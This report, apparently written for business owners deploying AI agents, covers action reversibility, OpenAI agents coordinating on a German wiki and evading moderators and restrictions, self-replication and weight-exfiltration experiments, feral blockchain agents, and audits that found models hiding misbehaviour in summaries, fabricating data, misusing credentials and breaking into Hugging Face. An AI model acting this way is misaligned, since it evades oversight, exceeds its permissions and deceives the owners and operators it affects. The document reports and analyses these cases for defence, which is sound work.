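An owner can foresee some of these problems before the agent acts. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose sorting an agent's actions into five classes by how reversible they are, so that the software around the agent can ask for approval before the agent does something permanent. The examples in the table come from the wholesaler's business.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
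|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside has changed | Reading last month's stock list | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state that no outsider has seen change | Editing a private order sheet after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited cost, to an acceptable equivalent | Placing an order that the supplier will cancel for a fixed fee | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
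| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who can log in to the company's bank account | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing recalls or makes up for the result | Emailing the customer list to a supplier | Never without explicit permission |

R1 has three strict conditions. Whoever reverses the action must have a full record of the earlier state, they must be able to restore it without help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A complete log of the agent's actions may meet the first condition, but it doesn't help with the other two. On the open internet, the third is the most likely to fail, and it becomes harder to meet over time. A mistake that the wholesaler could have reversed within the hour may be permanent a month later because a supplier has relied on it or the backup has expired.

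An action with several effects takes the class of its worst effect. An action the scheme does not cover counts as R4. Having a backup does not lower the class of a disclosure.

Waghmare and Sufi also tested what "undo" achieves in small, controlled cases. In one, an agent edited a text file and somebody else then changed a separate paragraph. In all four variants of the test, restoring the saved copy brought back the original file but erased the other person's work. A procedure that merged the versions removed the agent's edit and kept the later work. If both had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. Similarly, deleting a database table that an agent had created also deleted a row somebody had added since, although the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted.

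This is a nuisance when the mistake is five minutes old, but it is a much bigger problem for an owner who wants to go back six months, because her staff and suppliers have been building on the agent's changes the whole time.

The same action can also be reversible in one program and permanent in another. When the researchers closed and reopened a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box, the text came back in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. In Git, a program that tracks versions of files, the documented way of undoing a saved change lost the markers of an unfinished merge. An action labeled "restorable" therefore needs to be tested in the program where someone plans to rely on it.

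Waghmare and Sufi gave draft classes to 536 tools that agents can use. They put 333 in R0. Of the 203 that change something, 115 are in R4. These figures describe a catalogue of software, not how often agents do irreversible things.

The draft labels are also uncertain. Sufi reviewed 150 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 resulting ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher and six were lower. Sufi left only one of the 31 tools labelled R1 in that class and judged the other 30 harder to reverse. Some of the disagreements came from different assumptions about whether an outsider might see a change and who could restore it. One reviewer working with AI suggestions cannot settle which labels are right. But Sufi is one of the scheme's inventors and usually found "restorable" too optimistic, so an owner should probably not accept that label without checking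 it.

To test whether such classes would help, the researchers replayed recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. A guard using the classes would have asked for approval before that action in all 29, while a simpler rule, which asks before the agent writes anything, would have done so in 18. The guard would have asked in the other 11 because it treats web browsing as a way for private data to get out. It would have asked about 1.6 times per harmless run, almost exactly as often as the simpler rule. An agent that works around the clock would make a great many requests at that rate, and the study did not examine whether people would keep reading them.

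Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that they used artificial files and forms on local machines, left out simultaneous edits, and have no evidence that the scheme reduces harm in real use. The classes also depend on each tool doing what the agent asked. They do not measure severity, and an action that somebody can compensate for may still do serious harm first.

The scheme also depends on people knowing what an action does. People can misjudge even reading a web page, which looks like a clear case of R0. In May 2026, agents that OpenAI had intended only to read the web began writing to it.

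### The message board on DseWiki

DseWiki is a wiki for German-speaking software developers, run by Helmut Leitner, a developer in Austria. According to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, the site is 25 years old and had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade.

The fullest account of what happened there is *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published on 4 September 2026. In late August they had searched for signs of AI agents acting without permission on the internet, and found that agents had used the wiki to help each other with timed research questions. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki* explains that the questions came in rounds, that the agents had much less time after the first round, and that some received questions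 others had already answered. An agent that found the right page could therefore avoid repeating the work.

Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) describes the exercise as a likely test of hacking ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, describes it as ordinary, harmless web searches, which fits the timed questions better. If that is right, the agents did not need a hostile aim or a dangerous assignment to start leaving messages on a stranger's website.

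*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) gives a timeline of the agents' activity. They made their first test edits on a practice page on 11 May and began posting to DseWiki on 24 May. A moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and cleaned them up. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. On 19 June they noticed a pattern in the moderator's deletions and began making replacement pages. One posted a notice telling the others where to look if the original disappeared. The edits stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI had shut the agents down. A last burst of edits on a different topic followed on 1 and 2 July.

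Press reports usually give a total of more than 15,000 edits. ICTbusiness gives nearly 17,000, and also a figure of about 18,000 posts. The agents wrote new pages faster than the moderator could delete the old ones. Some posed as an administrator, using an almost identical account name, and looked for weaknesses in the site. The agents exchanged answers and ways of getting around OpenAI's restrictions. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, adds that they discussed how to preserve their messages if somebody shut them down.

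The agents had used names such as "OpenAIResearcher", and about 98.5 percent of their edits came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI often uses. Neither fact proves who ran them, but on 5 September OpenAI confirmed that "our agents wrote to several internet sites". Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* prints the full statement. The company had considered this an example of misalignment similar to those it had already reported. It had apparently known for some time, since addresses associated with OpenAI visited the wiki in June, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* (2026). OpenAI disputes the word "hacking", according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*.

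OpenAI could stop its agents, but it had no control over the pages they had written. Leitner and his moderators, who had not agreed to host the pages, could delete them. But by September the researchers had released their data with the report, and Willison had turned it into a database that anyone can download. The agents' messages, including the ones about getting around restrictions, would therefore still be available even if Leitner deleted every page. The researchers had good reason to publish, since other site operators may need to recognise the same activity.

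### What Wikimedia found

The Wikimedia Foundation searched its sites for similar activity and published the results on 5 October. Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026) reports that the foundation found edits it believes OpenAI's agents made. Almost all were tests in practice areas that ordinary readers do not see. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, and the foundation considers these edits "potentially malicious" attempts to fetch data from other services through the tool. Some agents also tried and failed to misuse a public note-taking tool in this way, while others used it to keep notes about their tasks. The foundation found no evidence that agents had coordinated through its systems or compromised them.

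The traffic was probably a bigger burden than the edits. The agents made millions of automated requests, crawled millions of pages and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to a service for searching Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts. This traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of that service in May, but the cause is uncertain because other bots were also heavily straining Wikimedia's systems. Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems* reports that OpenAI is reviewing the activity with the Wikimedia Foundation and has not independently verified that its agents played a part in the outage.

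Little of this is technically permanent, since editors can revert the edits and the outage ended. But the foundation paid for the extra traffic and for the staff who had to investigate. Selena Deckelmann, its chief product and technology officer, complained that the activity was difficult to investigate and attribute. Engadget's *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity* quotes her as saying that companies that profit from agents must help repair the damage they do. Wikimedia has engineers who can look for traces of this activity, but the operator of a small site may never learn that anything needs repair.

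### Public notes and the limits of a reset

A reset returns a system to an earlier known state. The operator loads the old weights, deletes the agent's local notes and starts a new instance with no record of what happened. But a reset doesn't remove the notes on DseWiki, which were never on the operator's computers. A restored model with live web access could read them like any other page.

Something close to this has already happened between instances. Agents on separate runs could pick up answers and techniques from DseWiki pages that other agents had written. Some of those pages contained instructions for agents that arrived later, according to noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to*. A restored model is in much the same situation as a newly started one. Its weights may be identical or very similar to those of the instances that wrote the notes, so it may well look in the same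 places and find the same advice useful.

It is still unclear how so many agents settled on one neglected website. Willison suggests that knowledge of the wiki may have entered the model's weights during training, so new agents started out knowing where to look. If he is right, restoring weights from before that training would remove the knowledge. But the pages would remain, and the restored model might find them through a web search.

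Erasing such notes is much easier when they are on the developer's own systems. Redwood Research, an AI safety group that took part in the investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face, reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on another unsanctioned board during the attack. That board was on an internal OpenAI system, which the company could clear. To clear the messages on public sites, OpenAI would need the help of every operator, including Leitner and a high school teacher whose chemistry wiki the agents had also edited. It would also need a complete list of the sites. Researchers had identified at least 12 more within a week of the first report, and volunteers were still finding others, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

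There is no evidence so far that old notes have caused a restored model to misbehave. The messages on DseWiki were mostly about the agents' tasks, and a well-behaved model could read the rest without following it. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark fears that agents' own communication channels could make it easier for them to develop misaligned goals, which would go well beyond anything on the wiki. But a single note can be enough to make a reset fail. If the wholesaler's agent had posted one somewhere about which spending limits her staff never check, the restored agent could find it and return to the habit that she had reset it to remove.

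The restored agent may also lack a record of what it did after the checkpoint. Waghmare and Sufi cite a system called ACRFence, which records an agent's irreversible effects so that the agent does not blindly retry them after it is restored. Without such a record, if the wholesaler restores its agent to Friday's state, the agent has no memory of paying a supplier on Saturday and may pay again.

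## Whether an AI can copy itself and run outside its developer's control

Self-replication, in which an AI copies its own weights and software to other computers and runs there, is the strongest form of irreversibility. If a working copy runs on a machine the developer doesn't control, the developer can't stop it by ending its own instances, cancelling every login and restoring earlier weights. The copy can keep acting and make further copies, while text and accounts left online do nothing by themselves.

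In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) classifies the release of autonomous AI models as almost impossible to reverse. Even if a model never left its developer, its deletion would be hard to confirm because weights are easy to copy. A developer that had deleted every copy might be unable to prove it to a suspicious government.

### Who holds the weights

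The wholesaler's agent is probably software that runs on a rented server and sends each request over the internet to a model on the developer's computers. If the agent copied that software to a dozen other servers, every copy would still depend on the developer's computers and would stop working as an agent once the developer refused its requests. For this reason, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, tested models that could run on local machines. They note that if an agent built on OpenAI's o1 copied itself, shutting down OpenAI's server would stop both the original and the copy.

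An agent that holds its own weights does not depend on a company to serve its model. Some developers publish their models' weights so that others can run them without asking permission. An agent running on one of these "open-weight" models can copy itself completely, including the weights, and no company can cut the copy off from the model.

A hosted agent can't copy its own model, but it could install an open-weight model on another machine and pass on its instructions, notes and logins. This successor might be less capable, and the original developer couldn't stop it by refusing to run the hosted model.

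### What a copy needs

To keep running outside its developer's control, an AI needs its weights, computers powerful enough to run them, a working installation, and money or some other way to keep using those computers. It also has to stay in operation after people start looking for it. If any of these is missing, the AI can't start running or can't continue. For example, a copy on rented computers will lose them when it can't pay, and it will stop running unless it finds a machine it doesn't have to pay for.

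Because an AI would have to meet every one of these requirements, it is less likely to succeed than the individual steps suggest. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that it had a 60 percent chance of meeting each of the five. Its chance of meeting all of them would be 0.6^5, or about 8 percent. But if it could make ten independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once would be about 55 percent. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether somebody notices the failed attempts and prevents another.

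Finding enough computers to run a copy of an AI is a smaller obstacle than the number used to train it suggests. According to Barnett, a leading model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips to train, but can then run on a cluster of only a few.

### How long the weights take to move

The size of a weights file is the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the model) multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte, which is about the figure Barnett gives for the largest open models. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so sending it over a connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second would take 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

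The table compares this with a 119-gigabyte file, the size of a 122-billion-parameter model in an experiment described below.

| Connection speed | 1 terabyte | 119 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 26 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 1.6 minutes |

A limit on outgoing data is useful because of these times. An agent that works mostly with text sends out little data. If a typical email takes up 10 kilobytes, a cap of 1 gigabyte a day would still let the wholesaler's agent send 100,000 emails a day. Under that cap, sending out a terabyte of weights would take 1,000 days. The cap works even if nobody knows the agent's goals or recognises what it is sending.

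A cap on outgoing data gives less protection when a developer has many customers. Ten million replies a day at 10 kilobytes each come to 100 gigabytes, so a cap set at that level would in principle let a terabyte out in ten days. A transfer that fast would leave no room for customers' replies, so somebody would probably notice. A smaller transfer spread over months would be harder to spot. The cap must also apply to the combined traffic on every route out of the data centre, and it wouldn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building.

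Developers can also shrink the file by storing each parameter less precisely, which usually makes the model somewhat worse. Pan and colleagues ran their first experiments with models stored at half a byte per parameter, which would halve all the times in the table.

Limits on outgoing data do not help if the copy stays inside the company. METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *Progress Report* (2026), it judged that agents in use there plausibly had the means and a motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents would run on their own without anyone knowing. The developer could still shut down such a deployment, but only if someone found it.

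An AI whose weights are published doesn't need to get them past its developer's security, because an outside machine can download them from public servers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, puts open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, tight control over a leading model's weights delays the spread of its abilities by less than a year. That delay is still useful if people use it to prepare.

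### Tests of self-replication

AISI uses RepliBench, which it published in 2025, to measure the skills an AI would need to copy itself. The benchmark has 20 groups of tasks, including passing the identity checks of financial services and buying computing time from a cloud company. On 11 of these groups, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

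AISI nevertheless considered models unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The tasks are simplified, and in a real attempt a model would have to complete several of them in sequence, undetected. The best models did well at getting money and computers but struggled to install themselves on the computers and keep their access. Because one failure is enough to end an attempt, these weaknesses matter more than an average score across separate tasks suggests.

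In another RepliBench result, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more than half the time on 15 of the 20 groups, where a pass meant that at least one of ten attempts succeeded. This is less alarming than it sounds, because a model that succeeds on only 7 percent of independent attempts will pass slightly more than half the time.

In December 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai had made a much stronger claim, that AI had crossed a "red line". They gave two open-weight models the software to operate a computer and told each to replicate itself on the same device. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B made a separate, working copy in five of ten trials, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B did so in nine. In a follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), the group presented its work as the first to test the task from beginning to end.

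The experiments show that fairly weak models could carry out a task of about 30 steps without help. It is much less clear that they passed an important threshold. The models already had their weights, a suitable computer and a working installation to imitate. They didn't have to earn anything or get into another machine, and nobody was trying to stop them. An ordinary computer virus also copies itself, and it does so despite efforts to stop it. Each model also had only ten trials, and five successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 24 to 76 percent.

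The group also reported that a model could avoid shutdown by copying itself. In that test, the researchers had added code that detected the shutdown signal and then instructed the model to do so. Because the model was following an instruction, the result is not evidence about whether it minded being shut down. In one failed trial, a system identified a possible conflict between programs and ended the one running its own model.

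*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study from Palisade Research, extended earlier work mainly by having models break into another machine. The researchers set up servers with deliberate security flaws and told agents to break in and install a working model. The open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models, whose weights stay with their developers, installed Qwen, producing the kind of successor described above.

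| Model | Released | Model installed | Successful runs, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Qwen | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Qwen | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Qwen | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Qwen | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | Qwen | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Qwen | 12 of 36 (33%) |
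| Qwen3.5-122B | not given | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | not given | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |

Refusals were common. The larger Qwen model refused in 77 of its 124 runs, so it succeeded in only 7 percent of all runs. But Air and colleagues found the refusals inconsistent, and anyone with a model's weights can train the model not to refuse.

The researchers also let the smaller Qwen model keep spreading from one machine to the next. After a single instruction, it spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The last copy was working when they stopped it.

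This is the best evidence so far that current models can perform the middle of the process in one go, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. The setting was easy, though. Each server had one simple flaw and lacked the defences a company would normally add. The researchers told the agent which server to attack, and every target had the chips and storage a model needs. Few servers reachable from the internet have such chips. Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable servers that have them is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but they did not test this step.

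All these experiments measure ability, and an AI with the ability may never use it. AISI had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously by the end of 2025, but models have tried under special conditions. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. Given the opportunity, it copied out its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in a control group. They also cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tested attempted self-replication under operational pressure. An owner who does not know her agent's goals can't rule out that her business will put it under such pressure.

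Anthropic and OpenAI have given autonomous replication less weight in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic once listed it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a release.

### Whether copies could support themselves

In 2024, METR described "rogue replication", in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown, as a distinct class of threat. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey that draws on METR's work, describes such agents as earning money, acquiring computers, installing copies of themselves and adapting to security measures. It argues that shutting down servers would no longer stop them. Copies that were better at earning money and hiding would outlast the others, so the population could become harder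 to remove even if no single copy planned it.

Whether an AI could copy itself and run outside its developer's control depends heavily on whether it can pay for its own computing. *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, an essay from CeSIA, an AI safety centre in Paris, compares the AI's earnings with the cost of renting a chip. If a suitable chip costs $1 an hour to rent, the AI must earn at least $1 an hour, continuously and without help, to keep running. If it earns more, it could save the surplus and pay for another copy, which would do the same.

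Existing figures allow a rough comparison between an agent's earnings and the rent for its hardware. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) cites a report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about $1.19 an hour. Air and colleagues estimate that the hardware for their smaller Qwen model rents for $1 to $2 an hour, and for the larger one, $5 to $8. The blogging agent's income would have just covered the lowest rent for the smaller model and fallen far short of the rent for the larger one. This is a single anecdote covering one week, so it cannot show that such earnings would last, and the $200 is income before expenses.

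Economic competition is a good reason to doubt that a rogue AI could earn enough to keep paying for new copies of itself. Anyone can rent the same chips, run the same open-weight model and sell the same work. Competition should push the price of that work down towards the cost of producing it, leaving little surplus for new copies. A rogue copy also has to hide, can't easily sign contracts, and competes with companies that run much better models. If a thousand copies each published 2,000 blog posts a week, they would compete with one another too. The CeSIA essay itself predicts that the number of copies will level off.

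The objection is weaker if the AI steals, because a copy on a hijacked server pays no rent and fraud can earn more than blogging. It is also weaker for an AI much more capable than the ones its competitors can rent, such as an unreleased model whose weights have leaked.

The other half of the dispute is whether people can remove copies fast enough. As with an infectious disease, the number of copies grows if each makes more than one new copy, on average, before somebody removes it, and shrinks if each makes fewer. In Palisade's experiments, a replication took 30 to 60 minutes. Air and colleagues compare this with the median of 10 days that companies take to detect an intrusion, according to the security company Mandiant. If those numbers held everywhere and copies kept finding suitable machines, they would spread far faster than people could remove them. But the shortage of suitable machines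 is likely to slow them long before defenders do.

Large transfers and heavily used chips can also reveal a copy, although AI companies and their customers produce the same signs every day. Removal is harder because it has to be complete. If defenders had a 99 percent chance of finding each of 100 copies, independently, they would find all of them only about 37 percent of the time. A single remaining copy with money or an unguarded server nearby could start spreading again.

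The CeSIA essay says early self-replicating AIs could probably be stopped, since they would be "very dumb" and might cause enough disruption to provoke a response. It uses the term "point of no return" only for replication with full adaptation, in which copies can modify themselves, hide successfully and resist shutdown. It gives a 60 percent chance that this would begin a gradual, irreversible loss of control. That number is the essayist's personal estimate, and no experiment has come close to testing it.

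An owner has to act before an agent starts copying itself. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, notes that once copies are running outside their owner's control, no one can force all of them to shut down. Before that happens, an organisation can limit an agent's computing resources, number of copies and total spending, or choose a model too weak to copy itself. The wholesaler could lower the limit on the payment card and stop the agent from renting servers. She can't judge which models are too weak, and the framework leaves that mostly to AI developers and safety researchers.

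### Agents built so that their owners cannot stop them

An AI can also end up outside its owner's control without escaping, if the owner deliberately puts it on systems designed to keep running even when people want to stop them.

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes how an AI agent could run outside its developer's control. A public blockchain is a shared record that thousands of independent computers maintain, so no single operator can alter it. Programs stored on it keep working even if their creators want to recall them. A protected part of a chip can generate and hold the agent's keys, so that not even the person who deployed the agent can read them or sign in its place. The agent receives income in its own digital wallet and spends it on the computing it needs.

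Owners might choose this arrangement simply to make money from an agent that trades around the clock. If the owner dies or loses the keys, the agent keeps trading, and nobody is left to correct it as its behaviour drifts. Hu and Fangting call such an agent "feralized", like a domestic animal that has gone wild. It can become uncontrollable without having had a bad aim, stolen anything or copied itself.

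The paper is explicitly speculative. It centres on an invented technical standard, dated 2035, that would require every such agent to have a human owner and an heir. The researchers developed the scenarios by playing a game of attack and defence with the help of language models, so the scenarios are not evidence of how often agents will outlive their owners.

Some of the technology exists, however. Hu and Fangting point to Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024 whose agents run on a blockchain with sealed hardware. The agents hold their own wallets and social media accounts, issue digital tokens to fund themselves, and create successors. An earlier study of the project found that some agents survived and others died out, so being hard to switch off has not guaranteed that an agent lasts.

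"Unstoppable" is also too strong a word for present systems. Sealed hardware keeps its host from reading the agent's secrets, but the host can still unplug the machine, and the agent must then find another host to keep running. In 2016 Ethereum blockchain users halted a rogue program called The DAO by changing the network's rules, though only after a bitter dispute. Hu and Fangting themselves list less drastic measures: websites can delist an agent's tokens, companies that issue digital currency can freeze its funds, and data services can refuse to serve it.

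These measures would cut off the agent's income without deleting the agent. An agent that cannot pay for its next transaction stops running, but anyone who puts money into its wallet can restart it, even decades later, as long as the blockchain still exists.

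## What an audit of months of activity can show

An owner who cannot establish what her agent wants can still review what it has done. An auditor could use the wholesaler's six months of records to settle some questions completely, such as how much the agent spent on packaging. It is much harder to show from the same records that the agent never did anything she would object to. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had to search their own records for misconduct they had missed, and their experience gives some idea of the difficulty.

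### The records an auditor works from

Transcripts are usually the most informative records, because they contain the agent's written reasoning as well as its actions and the replies it received. Network logs show which addresses a machine contacted, when, and how much data it exchanged, but they rarely reveal the contents, because most websites encrypt their traffic. The bank, the email provider and the supplier sites keep their own records of payments, messages and logins. A complaint from an outsider, such as a supplier who received a strange order, may also point the auditor to a particular day.

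An auditor with several kinds of record can compare them. If the transcripts contain 212 payments and the bank statements list 215, the wholesaler has three payments to explain that she would not have noticed from either record alone.

The comparison works best if the agent cannot edit at least one of the records. An agent's summaries of its own work are the least reliable records. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI discovered on 9 July that, during the training of its GPT-5.6 series, several instances of a model had inserted instructions into their summaries to hide mistakes or misaligned behaviour from the user. If the wholesaler reads only her agent's weekly report, she is relying on the agent to disclose its own mistakes and misbehaviour.

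### How misconduct escapes an audit

Some activity never appears in the auditor's records. The Monday packaging job runs on a rented server, so its traffic does not pass through the wholesaler's office network. The agent's transcripts may show only that the agent set the job up. If the hosting company deletes its logs after 30 days, nobody can recover what the job did in its first months.

Even a complete record doesn't help until somebody reads it. Anthropic had the transcript of one break-in for about seven months before it discovered what the model had done.

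An auditor can also read the record of a bad act and see nothing wrong. Financial Express describes an unreleased OpenAI model that was asked to list lakes larger than 5,000,000 square metres. The model found the right answer by running a program, but it also had to give a browser citation, so it uploaded a file to the internet to cite, without the user's knowledge. Anyone who checked the answer would have found it correct and apparently sourced. Another model, looking for earnings figures for a California county, used an exposed access key without permission. It failed to get the figures, made some up and presented them as data from the source it had been asked to use.

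Other effects happen outside the logs. A transcript contains only what the agent sends and receives, so if a supplier hires two drivers because the agent hinted at bigger orders, the transcript will include the hint but not the hiring. The agent may also misdescribe what it receives. Anthropic reports that when outside systems installed a malicious package Claude Mythos 5 had published, the model took them to be scripted actors in its exercise. An auditor who accepted that description would not have known that a real company had lost credentials.

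Adding readers would help with a backlog of transcripts but would not recover deleted logs. To learn about effects on suppliers or customers, the wholesaler has to ask them.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the wholesaler's agent took a million actions in six months. An auditor picks 10,000 of them at random, reads each one carefully and finds nothing wrong. If a share *p* of all the actions were bad, the chance of drawing *n* clean ones in a row would be about

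(1 − *p*)^*n*.

The chance of a sample with no bad actions falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If the true rate were any higher, such a sample would occur less than 5 percent of the time. The auditor can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate of bad actions is below 3 in 10,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

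That bound still allows 300 bad actions in a million. Whether this is reassuring depends on how much harm each one can do. The wholesaler can tolerate 300 slightly overpriced orders for tape, but 300 payments to a stranger could ruin her.

A single decisive act is much harder to find. The auditor has read 1 percent of the actions, so the chance that the sample contains that act is 1 percent. For a 95 percent chance of finding it, the auditor would have to read 950,000 of the million actions.

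| Bad actions among a million | Chance that a random 1% sample contains at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% |

Random sampling is therefore good at finding habits but poor at finding rare events. It would probably catch an agent that pads its invoices every day, but it would almost certainly miss a single email that sent the customer list to the wrong supplier, or the first bad act of an agent that had behaved well until then. The bound also covers only the six months sampled.

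A monitor can check actions as they happen instead of sampling them. Its chance of catching a particular act is the share of activity it covers multiplied by the share of bad acts it recognises. With 85 percent coverage and 90 percent recognition, it catches a decisive act 76.5 percent of the time (0.85 × 0.90) and misses it almost one time in four. Better recognition alone cannot raise the chance of catching it above 85 percent.

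False alarms also limit what an audit can show. If a company's agents take a million actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones, it raises about 1,000 false alarms a day. If there are also ten bad acts a day and the monitor flags nine, fewer than 1 percent of its alarms are real. At five minutes each, checking the alarms takes more than 80 hours a day, enough work for ten people. Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce the false alarms, but the monitor would also miss more bad acts.

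For a small business, it makes more sense to read every action of the kinds that can do lasting damage. The wholesaler could check all payments to new recipients, new accounts and emails with attachments. If these come to 2,000 of the million actions, she or her bookkeeper could read them in a week or two, and the limits of sampling would not apply to them. But she has to choose the right kinds. An owner who skipped everything labelled "web browsing" would have missed the edits to DseWiki, the German developers' wiki where OpenAI's agents left messages for one another.

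### Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's search for break-ins by its own models shows these limits in practice. After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic checked whether its models had done anything similar, beginning on 23 July with 141,006 runs of hacking evaluations in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found signs of internet access that day and stopped all its hacking evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents, which involved six of the runs.

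If Anthropic had read a random sample of 10,000 of the 141,006 runs, it would have had about a 64 percent chance of missing all six.

Anthropic relied on an "agentic search", in which an AI agent looks through the material, because there were so many transcripts and the company wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR's independent investigation. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained access to outside systems in January.

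The July search had therefore been incomplete, and nothing in its results showed this. The gap was discovered because someone had to assemble the transcripts for an outside investigator.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as training environments, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, and the logs of subagents, the helper agents that a model starts for part of a task. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 1.9 percent) with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

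This is much stronger evidence than the July result because it covers far more activity. Finding the four known cases again is a useful check, but a small one. A search that catches only 47 percent of such incidents would still find all four about 5 percent of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like when it designed the search. Planting a few hundred realistic cases among the transcripts and counting how many the search found would give a better estimate of the share it misses.

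The first-stage filter also limits what the search could find. A model that reached the internet would usually leave an address in its transcript, so the filter is well suited to finding the problem Anthropic was worried about. It is less suited to finding other misconduct, such as sabotage inside a test environment, which might involve no outside address.

The reviewer in the second stage was an AI model, and such a reviewer may accept an agent's excuses. Anthropic tested several of its current safeguards on the incidents. New monitors that can block an action as it happens caught the behaviour reliably. The cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a publicly released model, would have blocked the three incidents from the July report, and a filter from products such as Claude Code would have blocked two of them. Monitors that read the models' reasoning afterwards caught every incident except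 the one involving Mythos 5, which was rated as posing no risk to anyone because the model claimed to be in a simulation. An auditor can reduce this risk by having a separate reviewer judge the actions without seeing the agent's explanation.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that hardly any other developer could run a search on this scale, and that Anthropic still didn't find an incident from January until August. It adds that companies have to report incidents only once they know about them, and that finding out is expensive.

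### The break-in at Hugging Face

The Hugging Face case was different, because OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs weeks before the attack. In late May, an internal team observed agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged agents probing OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation and found the agents using an internal software server as a message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

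The agents' activity overloaded the server on 4 July. Responders investigated the next day and found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the weaknesses they had found. The hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July. The leaders handling the problem did not understand that agents had been cooperating across separate runs. By 8 July agents were back on the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran their own code on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

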